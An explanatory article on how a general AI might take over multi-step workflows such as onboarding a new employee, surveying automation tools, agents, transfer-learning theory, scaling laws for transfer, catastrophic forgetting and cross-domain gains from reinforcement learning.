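# How a general AI would replace multi-step workflows: transfer learning and the coordination of many systems

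## What a workflow is and how a general AI would replace it

A workflow is a job with several steps that depend on one another and usually pass through several programs or people, such as processing an insurance claim or hiring a new employee. Companies have used software to run parts of such jobs since at least the 1990s, but somebody generally had to write down the steps first. Artificial general intelligence, or general AI, would remove that requirement. It is a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people at any mental task, although Bergmann and Downie point out in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (2024) that researchers do not agree on what would qualify or how to build it. In many popular accounts, a person gives such a system one instruction and it does the rest.

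### One instruction, ten steps

Suppose a company has just hired Priya, and her manager says, "Get Priya ready to start on Monday." That one instruction involves at least ten tasks.

| Step | Task | Cannot begin before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create her record in the human resources (HR) system | – |
| 2 | Check her right to work in the country | 1 |
| 3 | Create her user account | 1 |
| 4 | Assign her software licences | 3 |
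| 5 | Order her laptop | 1, and the manager's approval |
| 6 | Put her on the payroll | 1 and 2 |
| 7 | Issue her building pass | 1 |
| 8 | Book her induction | 3 |
| 9 | Send her a welcome message | 3, 5 and 8 |
| 10 | Check that everything is in place | all the others |

Some of these dependencies come from data. For example, the user account takes Priya's name and start date from the HR record. Others come from law or company policy, such as the rule that nobody goes on the payroll before the right-to-work check. Once step 1 is done, steps 2, 3, 5 and 7 can run at the same time (if the manager has approved the laptop), then 4, 6 and 8, then 9, then 10. Extra staff or software can't reduce this to fewer than five rounds, because steps 1, 3, 8, 9 and 10 must be done one after another.

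The steps also take place in different programs, which belong to different departments. *Robotic Process Automation*, an editorial by van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl, gives a very similar example. A large university hires hundreds of people a year and has to enter each of them separately in its systems for salaries, pensions, personnel, teaching and finance, some of which have no connection to one another. Employees act as what the editorial calls "glue" between these systems, retyping the same facts and trying to keep them consistent.

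### Automation that follows fixed steps

The simplest way to automate one of Priya's steps is to write a script, a short program that runs the same commands in the same order every time. A script could create a user account whenever a new HR record appears.

A workflow engine handles the order of the steps. Somebody first writes a process definition. The Workflow Management Coalition's *Terminology & Glossary* (1996), an industry body's attempt to standardize the vocabulary, defines this as a network of activities with their relationships and the criteria for starting and finishing. The engine then starts each activity when its pre-conditions are met. In Priya's case, it would start the tasks for the right-to-work check, the user account and the building pass together as soon as the HR record existed, put the laptop request on the manager's task list, and hold back the final check until every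 branch had finished. If the process can go two ways, the definition needs a branch for each.

Companies also use software robots, which click and type in existing programs as a clerk would, an approach called robotic process automation. Van der Aalst and colleagues explain that it appeals to companies because they can keep their old systems and replace only the person using them. A robot handles less of a process than an engine does. *What is Business Process Automation Anyway?* (2025) contrasts early workflow systems, which managed and coordinated work, with robots, which perform particular tasks. *Agentic Business Process Management* (2025) likewise judges robots unsuited to running a process from end to end. A company might well use both, with an engine to determine when the payroll step is due and a robot to fill in the payroll form.

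### Why fixed steps break

All of this works only for cases that somebody foresaw. O'Reilly's *Why you should care about robotic process automation* describes a script that moves the cursor to the right spot, checks that the right window is active and clicks "OK". If an unexpected dialog box covers the button, the script stops, whereas a person would close the box. Programmers write instructions for handling errors, but *SHIELDA* (2025), a paper on failures in AI workflows, notes that these instructions cover predictable failures such as a missing file or a lost connection.

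Priya's case could halt the workflow for many reasons. She might have only one legal name when the payroll form requires a surname, or her manager might be on leave, so that nobody approves the laptop. People can at least see when the workflow has halted. Van der Aalst and colleagues worry more about the robot that carries on after circumstances have changed and makes wrong decisions for some time before anyone notices. This would happen if the right-to-work rules changed and the robot kept applying the old ones.

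How much this costs depends on how often the surrounding systems change. In *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models*, Wornow, McIntyre and colleagues (2024) interviewed leaders at two organisations that had tried software robots. A hospital spent about 18 months on a billing robot that handled two narrow workflows, for one insurer and one department, and saved about a fifth of one employee's working time. Quarterly updates to the hospital's records system and constant changes to insurers' websites kept breaking it. A large company did better with a robot for invoices, which allowed five employees to do the work of twenty. But the robot was only 60% accurate at first and needed six months of corrections to reach 95%, and two people monitored it full-time because a single wrong invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Both organisations declined to extend the robots to other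 workflows. Two interviews by researchers who were proposing an AI replacement cannot show how common such problems are, but they do show that organisations can spend heavily on building, correcting and monitoring these robots.

Writing more rules soon brings little further benefit. Van der Aalst and colleagues describe how a fifth of case types typically account for four-fifths of all cases. Automating those common types is worthwhile, but the remaining cases are spread across many rare types, each too infrequent to justify the programming. People handle these cases by hand, which takes much longer per case.

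### The claim, and its two halves

General AI is supposed to take over this long tail along with everything else. In the popular version of this claim, given by the technology news site Built In, such an AI would have common sense and could transfer what it has learned, and complex tasks and workflows would become "AI-powered". In the example, the manager would type one sentence, and by Monday Priya would have an account, a pass and a laptop without anyone having scripted the steps.

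The ten steps would still exist, and there might be more of them. TechTarget's *AI agents can speed up work without simplifying it* suggests that a ten-step process for a person could become a fifty-step process when software runs it, since software can do more checks and take smaller actions. The AI would now work out the steps and carry them through, which requires two different abilities.

A general AI must carry out steps that nobody trained it to do, such as using this company's pass system or entering an employee with only one name on its payroll form. It therefore depends on transfer, which is the effect, good or bad, of learning one task on performance at another. It must also coordinate separate systems so that they act as one. For example, payroll must wait for the right-to-work check, and the welcome message must give the login that IT created. An AI could have either ability without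 the other. It might fill in every form correctly but order the laptop before anybody had approved it, or do the steps in the right order until it got stuck at an unfamiliar pass system.

### What the AI consists of

A model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, billions of them in the models discussed here, and training sets those numbers. Language models take in text, and often images, and produce text. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, teaches a model to predict a broad mass of text and other data. Developers may follow it with fine-tuning, further training on a narrower set of examples or tasks, such as a few thousand well-answered HR queries. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Priya's employer would probably pay to use a finished model rather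 than train one, and that model was very likely not trained on the employer's own systems.

The finished model cannot create a user account either. Weber stresses in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (2026) that a language model can only produce text. To act, it needs other software, which it uses through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request for another program to do something and return a result. For step 3, the model would write the name of a function that creates accounts, along with Priya's details. The harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, limits and instructions, would run that function and return the result to the model. The harness also holds the passwords, so the model doesn't need them.

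An agent is a model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again until it judges the task complete. (Weber notes that some authors call any component that answers a prompt an agent, while others insist on planning or some control over what happens next.) The loop separates an agent from a workflow engine. A person fixes an engine's sequence in advance, branches included, whereas an agent's model picks each step as it goes and decides when to stop. When the payroll form rejects Priya's single name, an agent can read the error message and try something else, though it may not try the right thing.

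The agent's loop has to fit inside the context window, the amount of text and other input a model can take into account at once. Every form the agent opens and every reply it receives takes up some of that space. In *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025) had to cut an invoice-reading task to a single page of four invoices because their agent could not keep track of more.

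The same experiment gives an idea of what a company gains and loses by replacing a fixed sequence with an agent. Průcha and colleagues compared a commercial software robot with an agent on three standard office exercises. The robot succeeded in all thirty of its runs. The agent succeeded in nine of ten runs at watching a share price and six of ten at the invoice exercise, and it froze during its only attempt at copying a spreadsheet into a web form. However, the agent was faster to set up. The share price exercise took about 10 minutes, against 38 for the robot, and the invoice exercise took about 15 minutes, against about four hours for the robot, including an hour lost to a developer's mistake. The web form rearranged its fields in every round, and the agent found the right ones without difficulty until it froze. The robot also found them, but its developer knew the fields would move and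 could build for it. The agent's model dates from 2025 and its success rates are already out of date, but the difference in set-up time is more likely to last.

Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, ran a similar test on real work, fetching breast-scan reports for 69 patients from a laboratory's website. The script took 16 seconds per patient and the agent took 207. A report cost 3 cents by script and about 19 by agent. The script was 98.9% accurate and the agent 96.5%, but the agent was less consistent. It missed five reports in the first round and none a week later, on the same patients. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small and by then fairly old model, and the website's layout never changed, so the test did not measure the agent's main advantage, which is coping with such changes. The speed gap depends less on these conditions,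 because an agent has to run a language model before every click and a script does not. For Priya's user account, which the company creates the same way for everybody, a script is probably still the better tool, and a sensible agent would call it.

### Two views of where general ability would come from

One view expects general ability to come from a single, broadly trained model. IBM's *Beyond big models* links this view to Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and to the idea that neural networks become more intelligent as they grow. The best argument for it is that skills overlap. Reading a visa, making sense of a payroll error and writing a friendly welcome message all draw on language and a general grasp of how offices work. A model that has learned these once can use them in all ten steps and in an extra step that nobody planned, whereas each specialist system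 would have to learn them separately. A single model also avoids losing information in handovers. If the HR record mentions that Priya uses a wheelchair, the model that wrote the record can also book an accessible induction room. Supporters can add that translation, image captioning and speech transcription once needed separately built networks, and that one model can now do all three.

The other view is that general ability will come from many specialised systems working together. Drexler (2019) develops this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* under the name Comprehensive AI Services. He defines a service as anything that performs a task for somebody, such as translating a text or designing a part. He pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile covering part of it, with larger tiles for broader services. Each request goes to the nearest service, and some services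 develop new ones to fill gaps between the tiles. The system as a whole is general because it can keep extending its coverage, even if no single service is general.

Drexler's main argument comes from the division of labour. The most capable entities today are organisations of specialists. A chemist and an accountant can train in parallel because neither needs much of what the other knows, and the manager who coordinates them needs to know only a little of both. Drexler expects the same to hold for machines. He cites a translation network in which thousands of small components came to specialise in different aspects of language during training, without anyone assigning their roles. He argues that a single sealed system built for a complicated job would still divide the labour internally, where nobody could inspect it.

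*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) updates this view for agents. It describes a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that together can do what a general AI would do, though none of them is general. In one example, the network produces a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, takes the request and divides the job. Agent B searches for news and company filings, agent C extracts the figures from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to find the trends. Agent A then combines the results.

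Tomašev and colleagues base part of their case on cost. The strongest model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and a market of specialists develops to supply them. They also argue that a group can overcome the limits of any one member, such as a context window that is too small or a tool it isn't allowed to use. Setting Priya up would suit such a network, with one agent cleared for payroll data and another for the door system. The agents might also hire people for narrow physical jobs, such as giving Priya her laptop. Tomašev and colleagues add that there might be no clear moment when a patchwork AGI arrives. They would look for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members could solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields.

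A single model relies mainly on transfer and a patchwork mainly on coordination, but each needs some of both. One model preparing Priya would still have to operate half a dozen programs that were never built to work together. A network of specialists would still need a component that can route a case nobody listed to the right specialist. Bergmann and Downie describe systems that already mix the two in practice, in which a central agent, often a language model, hands parts of a job to specialist models. Drexler counts reusing a specialised service in a new setting as a form of transfer learning.

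## How learning one task helps with another

Traditionally, developers train a machine learning system from scratch for each job. They collect examples, train the system on them and assume that future cases will resemble the examples. When the cases change, they collect new examples and train again. *A Survey on Transfer Learning*, by Pan and Yang, presents transfer as a way to avoid much of this work.

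In transfer learning, a domain is a set of possible inputs and the probability of each one. A task is a set of possible answers and the rule that links inputs to answers, which the system has to learn from examples. Transfer learning uses knowledge from a source domain and a source task to help the system learn the rule for a target task in a target domain. The domains, the tasks, or both must differ.

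Suppose Priya's employer has a program for step 2 that reads an identity document and answers yes or no when asked if the holder may work. It learned from documents at head office, and the company now wants to use it at a new office abroad. The domain could differ because other kinds of document are common there or the documents use another alphabet. The task could differ because the new country has a third answer, such as "yes, for up to twenty hours a week", or its law treats the same visa differently.

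Transfer is positive if the program does better at the new office than it would have without its head-office training, and negative if it does worse. Closely related domains can cause negative transfer, as can the unrelated ones that Pan and Yang associate with it. A program that has learned to accept student visas may keep accepting them in a country where students can't work, and a program without that training might learn the local rule sooner.

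### A limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how wrong such a program can be after the move. For yes-or-no decisions, they proved that

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The full theorem has one more term, which allows for estimating d from a limited sample and shrinks as the sample grows.

The source error is the share of head-office documents that the program gets wrong. Developers can measure it and usually reduce it with more training.

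The quantity d measures how far the two domains differ in ways that could affect the program's answers. Any two rules the program could have learned disagree on some fraction of documents at head office and some fraction abroad. The largest difference between these two fractions, over all pairs of rules, is ½d. For example, two rules might agree on every passport at head office but disagree on a third of the residence cards abroad, in which case head-office training gives no reason to prefer either. Estimating d requires documents from both offices but not their correct answers. Ben-David and colleagues approximate this kind of distance by training a second classifier to tell which domain an input came from. The more accurate this classifier is, the further apart the domains are.

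The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single rule can achieve across the two domains. If a visa permits work in one country but not the other, and the program's only input is the visa, no rule can be right in both countries, so λ is large.

With made-up figures of 2% for the source error, 10% for ½d and 3% for λ, the program would be wrong on at most 15% of documents at the new office. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so the actual error might well be much lower.

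Telling the program which country it is working in would reduce λ, because one rule could then cover both laws. But it could also increase d, since two rules might now agree on every document from head office and disagree on every document from abroad. The program would still need another source for the new country's law, because the head-office examples don't contain it.

For a task unlike anything in training, ½d can approach 1, and the theorem then doesn't rule out the program being wrong every time. The program may still do better, because the distance depends on the worst pair of rules, and training may never produce either of them. However, *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) collects proofs that some failures are unavoidable without further information. A learner that sees no answers from the target can be wrong more than half the time if the domains are far apart, even if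 the correct answers follow the same rule in both domains and some available rule does well in both. The same can happen if the domains are close but no available rule does well in both.

The obvious remedy is to train the program on correct answers from the new domain. Ben-David and colleagues show that the distance between domains matters less as training gives more weight to examples from the new domain, although a rule learned from only a handful of examples is unreliable. The first fifty documents at the new office, checked by an HR officer, might help the program more than another ten thousand from head office.

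All this applies only loosely to language models. They produce text rather than yes-or-no answers, and their pre-training covers so much that it is hard to tell which tasks are new to them.

### How much practice pre-training can replace

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much models gain from transfer in practice. They trained some models only on code in the programming language Python, and others on English text first and Python afterwards. They then worked out how much extra Python a model without the English would have needed to predict unseen code equally well. They called this amount the "effective data transferred". When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted it:

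T = k × Fᵅ × Nᵝ

Here T is the effective data transferred and F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, both measured in characters. N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), excluding those that encode its vocabulary and word positions. For transfer from English to Python, the fitted constants were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For example, a model might have 40 million parameters and receive 300,000 characters of Python, roughly the length of a short novel. Raising 300,000 to the power 0.18 gives about 9.7, and raising 40 million to the power 0.38 gives about 774. Multiplying both numbers by 19,000 gives about 142 million characters, or 475 times as much Python as the model received. Hernandez and colleagues label the same case on their graph as roughly 1,000 times, so the formula is off by a factor of about two here. The table shows what happens when the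 model or the amount of Python is ten times larger.

| Parameters | Python for fine-tuning (characters) | Effective data transferred (characters) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| 400 million | 300,000 | 341 million | 1,140 |
| 40 million | 3 million | 215 million | 72 |

A larger model benefits more from the same pre-training. Adding Python data also increases the amount transferred, but that amount grows much more slowly than the Python data itself, so the ratio of transfer to Python data falls. Transfer is therefore most useful when examples are scarce, as for a company with one unusual payroll form. Hernandez and colleagues also found that, with little Python available, models trained only on Python stopped improving as they grew, while pre-trained models kept improving.

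Pre-training helped more when half of the data was code in other programming languages, which is closer to Python. k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. For the 40-million-parameter model, that means about 546 million characters, nearly four times as much. Hernandez and colleagues had expected a larger gain, and concluded that training on Python itself is much better where possible.

Pre-training could also do harm. When there was plenty of Python to train on, the smallest models did worse if they had been pre-trained on English, and even 10 or 100 times as much Python as they should have needed didn't fix this. Hernandez and colleagues call this effect "ossification" and note that large models might behave differently.

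The models were small for their time, the largest roughly a hundredth the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The experiment covered one pair of fields and measured how well models predicted text, so its constants can't be used to estimate whether a current model can run payroll. The advantage of size seems to extend beyond code. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) finds that in particle physics, too, larger models benefit more from pre-training.

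Comparing more pairs of subjects also makes negative transfer easier to see. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on human languages, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They scored 1,444 pairs by whether training on one language reduced the practice a model needed in another, measuring 80 pairs directly and estimating the rest. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, whereas Urdu and Pashto had negative transfer with every other language in the comparison. A score below zero means interference, and pairs with a common script averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for other pairs. Adding languages generally made a model worse at each one, but the effect was smaller in larger models. So similarity is a good guide to transfer, and a model that learns many things needs enough capacity to hold them.

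### Shared representations

A large model can transfer knowledge by using the same internal parts for different tasks. Researchers look for these parts by identifying features, which are patterns of activity in a model that correspond to recognisable concepts. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness, while separate features represented the language and determined the right word. Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of this process, 20 were active in all three languages.

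The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model now gave a synonym in each language. This is better evidence than the overlap alone because it shows that the shared features help produce the answer. However, the replacement was rather forceful, at six times the features' normal strength.

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Haiku shares more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does, which fits the finding that transfer grows with size. English is still a kind of default in Haiku, but *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) finds shared representations even in models trained without a dominant language.

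An example from arithmetic is closer to office work. Haiku has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Anthropic's researchers found it active in ordinary sums, a table of astronomical observation times and academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. It added 36 to 1959 and got 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Probably nobody set out to teach the model to date journals, and it could use the same arithmetic to work out when Priya's probation ends.

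The method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts. It shows how transfer can happen, but not how often a model with the right feature will use that feature on an unfamiliar task.

### Further training

Developers can also adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which changes its weights (its adjustable numbers). Hernandez and colleagues measured this kind of transfer, but they tested it only on the same kind of text used for fine-tuning. Using new facts in a different way is harder. For example, a model fine-tuned on the statement that B's mother is A may be unable to say who A's son is.

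Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this with invented facts, so that pre-training couldn't help. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on descriptions of fictional celebrities in which the name came first. Given a description and asked for the name, the model had close to zero accuracy. When they put the entire dataset in the context window instead of fine-tuning on it, accuracy was close to perfect. A model fine-tuned on "Dana's newest team member is Priya" might therefore be unable to name Priya's manager.

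To remedy this, they had a model read the training documents in its context window and write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences. They then added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the expanded data matched in-context learning and sometimes beat it. Even without these additions, fine-tuning managed some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger, coherent body of knowledge. Fine-tuning also has an advantage on narrower tasks. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that it beats in-context learning when models learn the grammar of an artificial language and are tested on that same grammar. Fine-tuning would therefore suit a company that processes thousands of similar forms better than one that wants answers about its organisation chart.

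### Learning from the context window

With in-context learning, the user puts examples or documents in the context window, and the model uses them while they are there, without any change to its weights. Priya's employer would probably use this method, giving the model the manual for the pass system and its own policy on new employees.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn from such documents. Experts wrote or adapted 500 sets of material, including the laws of a fictional country, new programming languages and the manual for a drone delivery system, and wrote 1,899 tasks based on them. A model that didn't see the documents solved under 1% of the tasks. With the documents, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

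According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, a response has to satisfy all of a task's criteria to pass, and tasks have nearly 17 on average. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion would solve only about a quarter of the tasks, so a low score doesn't mean that models learned almost nothing from the documents. Still, a workflow often has to meet a similar standard. An account for Priya that has the right name, email address and start date but gives her access to everyone's salaries is a failure.

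Dou and colleagues found that many of the failures came from models ignoring what was in the documents. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) supports this, tracing 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or its documents. It also reports that twelve methods for helping models use the material gave only limited gains over putting everything in the prompt. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5.1, so the scores are probably out of date, but users can't assume a model will follow a manual just because they supplied it.

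### What replacing a workflow demands

A general AI would first have to handle tasks that were absent from its training. An unfamiliar pass system probably resembles many that the model has read about, so a large model may need few examples to use it. Researchers measure how far this transfer extends by training reasoning models in one subject and testing them in others, and by giving agents software they haven't seen.

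A general AI must also recognise when old knowledge doesn't apply. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models did almost perfectly on most famous probability puzzles, but their accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when the same puzzles were disguised. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. In one test, several models still recommended switching after the problem had been changed to make that the wrong choice. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) examines the same weakness with slightly altered logic puzzles.

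Everyday knowledge can mislead a model in this way too. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions about going somewhere nearby for a car wash or a repair. Walking is usually sensible for a short trip, but here it would leave the car at home. Models averaged 40% on questions with such unstated physical constraints. They have the relevant knowledge about cars but follow the more common pattern. Likewise, a model that has seen a thousand payroll forms might split Priya's single name in two because nearly everyone else has a surname.

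Anthropic's work on Haiku suggests one reason why familiarity is risky. When somebody asks about a person, features that make the model decline to answer are active by default, and features for well-known people suppress them. This can happen even when the model recognises the name but knows little else about the person, and it then makes up an answer. If something similar happens with software, a new version of a well-known payroll program could be riskier than one the model has never encountered, because the model would be less likely to check the manual.

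Finally, training a model on a new task can damage its earlier abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, which the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) traces back to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. This happens because many tasks share the same weights, so an adjustment that improves performance on one task can worsen it on another.

The training method strongly affects how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated skills. Reinforcement learning improved the model at the new task with almost no loss elsewhere, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, caused substantial forgetting for the same improvement.

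Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to on-policy training, in which the model learns from answers it has just produced. The old model was already fairly likely to give these answers, so learning from them changes the model less than imitating answers from elsewhere. They measured the change by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to possible answers on the new task. The size of the change accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. In the image experiment, they also constructed correct answers that were as close as possible to the old model's own. Supervised fine-tuning on these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that, at least in a simple case, the size of the change matters more than the training method.

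In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also credit on-policy data with reducing forgetting, based on experiments with two model families. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's internal circuits but learns the new task more slowly, and that KL divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting.

A simpler precaution is replay, which mixes old training data with the new. The Jupiter-N developers used both original data and answers from the unmodified model. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) gives a formula that predicts forgetting from the size of the model, the amount of new data and the share of old data in the mix. Developers can therefore use small trials to estimate forgetting before starting a large training run.

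A model may still have some of the skills it seems to have forgotten. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reviews an earlier study in which Kotha and colleagues argue that fine-tuning distorts how a model infers which task it is facing, rather than erasing the ability. If so, a different prompt might recover some of these skills.

Priya's employer can avoid forgetting altogether by putting its manuals in the context window instead of changing the model's weights. But the model then retains nothing from the job unless other software stores it, so it has to start again from the same manuals when the next employee joins.

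## Transfer between subjects in language models

Developers do much of their reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers, and they hope the model will also get better at other work. Researchers test this by training a model in one subject and comparing its scores in other subjects before and after. Training on mathematics usually improves scores in programming and science. The evidence that it helps with tasks closer to office work is much weaker.

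### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. They used four tests of mathematics, four of other reasoning (programming, science, planning and medicine), and four of tasks that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions or answering questions about a passage.

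They summarised the results in a Transferability Index. For each test, they divided the model's gain by its score before the training, then averaged these relative gains within each group of tests. The index for a group is

TI = 100 × (average relative gain in that group) ÷ (average relative gain in mathematics)

An index of 50 means the model improved half as much as it did in mathematics, and a negative index means it got worse. In the comparison of training methods, all nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning got worse on the tests that need little reasoning, although eight improved at reasoning outside mathematics. Four of the five models trained by reinforcement learning improved on both.

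These models also differed in size and training data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy imitated correct step-by-step solutions written by a larger model. Another wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The table gives average scores in per cent.

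| Tests | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for other reasoning after reinforcement learning, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

The averages make the transfer look broader than it was. Most of the gain in other reasoning came from a single planning test, on which reinforcement learning raised the score from 10.7% to 65.4%. Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 68.6%, so perhaps the original model just wasn't giving its answers in the expected form. The programming test is more convincing evidence of transfer, since the score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% with reinforcement learning and fell to 21.9% with supervised fine-tuning. On following instructions, reinforcement learning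 did better only because it left the score almost unchanged, at 70.0%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it from 69.2% to 42.3%.

The index can also mislead because it divides by the gain in mathematics. A third copy imitated solutions that the larger model wrote with its reasoning mode switched off. Because this copy gained little in mathematics, its index for the tests that need little reasoning was −250, compared with −41 for the copy that imitated full reasoning. Yet it scored higher on those tests, 29.0% to 21.1%.

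### Why it matters who wrote the answers

Reinforcement learning is a form of on-policy training. Such training limits forgetting because it changes the model less, and it seems to help transfer for the same reason. Huan and colleagues asked models trained with reinforcement learning and with supervised fine-tuning to write a resignation email. The first model's email had 14 words or word fragments that the original model would have ranked differently at that point. The second's had 158, including "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in the working for a mathematics problem.

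This comparison can't show that on-policy answers are the cause, because reinforcement learning also differs from imitation in other ways, such as making wrong answers less likely. The version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 adds experiments on this point and identifies on-policy training as the key to transfer, even when the model learns by supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found something similar for forgetting, and also tested how recent the answers need to be. Training on answers the model wrote before training began did not prevent forgetting well enough. Having the model write new answers for each epoch, or pass through the training data, largely did, and this takes less computation than generating answers continuously.

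Some of the damage from imitating another model may be superficial. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes models that got worse at reasoning after training on another model's answers to ordinary chat requests. They had mainly picked up a style of reasoning that suited them badly, and a little further training in their original style, on unrelated material, restored most of their performance.

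Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, give the best reason to doubt that transfer requires on-policy training. They also started from Qwen3-14B-Base and had it imitate about 20,000 correct mathematics solutions by a larger model. After one epoch they saw the same weak transfer as Huan and colleagues, who had trained for one and a half. They then continued to eight epochs. Scores in other subjects typically fell at first, recovered and ended above where they had started:

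| Test | Before training | After eight epochs of mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.7% | 66.0% |
| Programming | 37.5% | 55.1% |
| Graduate-level science | 44.1% | 63.3% |
| Broad knowledge | 61.8% | 74.4% |
| Following instructions | 64.2% | 68.9% |

This worked only with good solutions and a capable model. When Ren and colleagues used human-written solutions of mixed quality, some with missing steps, the programming score fell to 20.4%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse on every test, even in mathematics. With the same problems and number of training steps, imitation led to higher scores than reinforcement learning on all five reasoning tests, but the two methods used different amounts of computation.

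On-policy training is therefore a fairly safe way to preserve a model's existing abilities, but a strong model can also transfer skills between subjects if it trains on another model's solutions for long enough. Huan and colleagues may have stopped training during a temporary dip in performance, before it could recover.

### Where the gains stop

On-policy training doesn't guarantee transfer either. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models that had gone through reinforcement learning with their earlier versions. The 16 tests covered mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive" reasoning, which included medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 points in the others. Twelve of the 18 got worse outside their own subjects, three of them by more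 than 23 points, while one programming model improved by 24.

Training on either mathematics or programming improved models' scores in both. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in programming, while those trained only on programming gained 15.4 points in mathematics and 9.5 in programming. But models trained on either or both lost an average of 0.3 points in the knowledge-intensive subjects.

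The 18 models had different training data and settings, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a single model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems from one of the three areas. No copy improved significantly in the other two areas combined, and the mathematics and programming copies got significantly worse. The mathematics copy improved at programming, but its losses in the knowledge-intensive subjects outweighed that gain. The copy trained on knowledge-intensive problems improved in mathematics but got worse in its own area.

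Hu and colleagues think transfer depends on the structure of the reasoning. Mathematics and programming both use precise logical steps, whereas law, medicine and finance require interpretation and background knowledge that vary by field. This fits the results of a finance model whose score at checking claims against tables fell from 64% to 48% after reinforcement learning. However, a model with 1.5 billion parameters may simply have had too little medical or legal knowledge to reason with. Ren and colleagues found that larger models transferred more, but when Hu and colleagues compared existing models of different sizes, the larger ones mostly widened their lead in the subjects they were trained on.

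Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, split the subjects up further. They collected 3,000 problems in each of six subjects: mathematics, programming, science, logic, tables and simulation (working out what code will do without running it). They then used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of Qwen2.5, an older Alibaba model, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models improved readily at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other subjects, but improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless trained on them directly. The pattern was much the same at both sizes.

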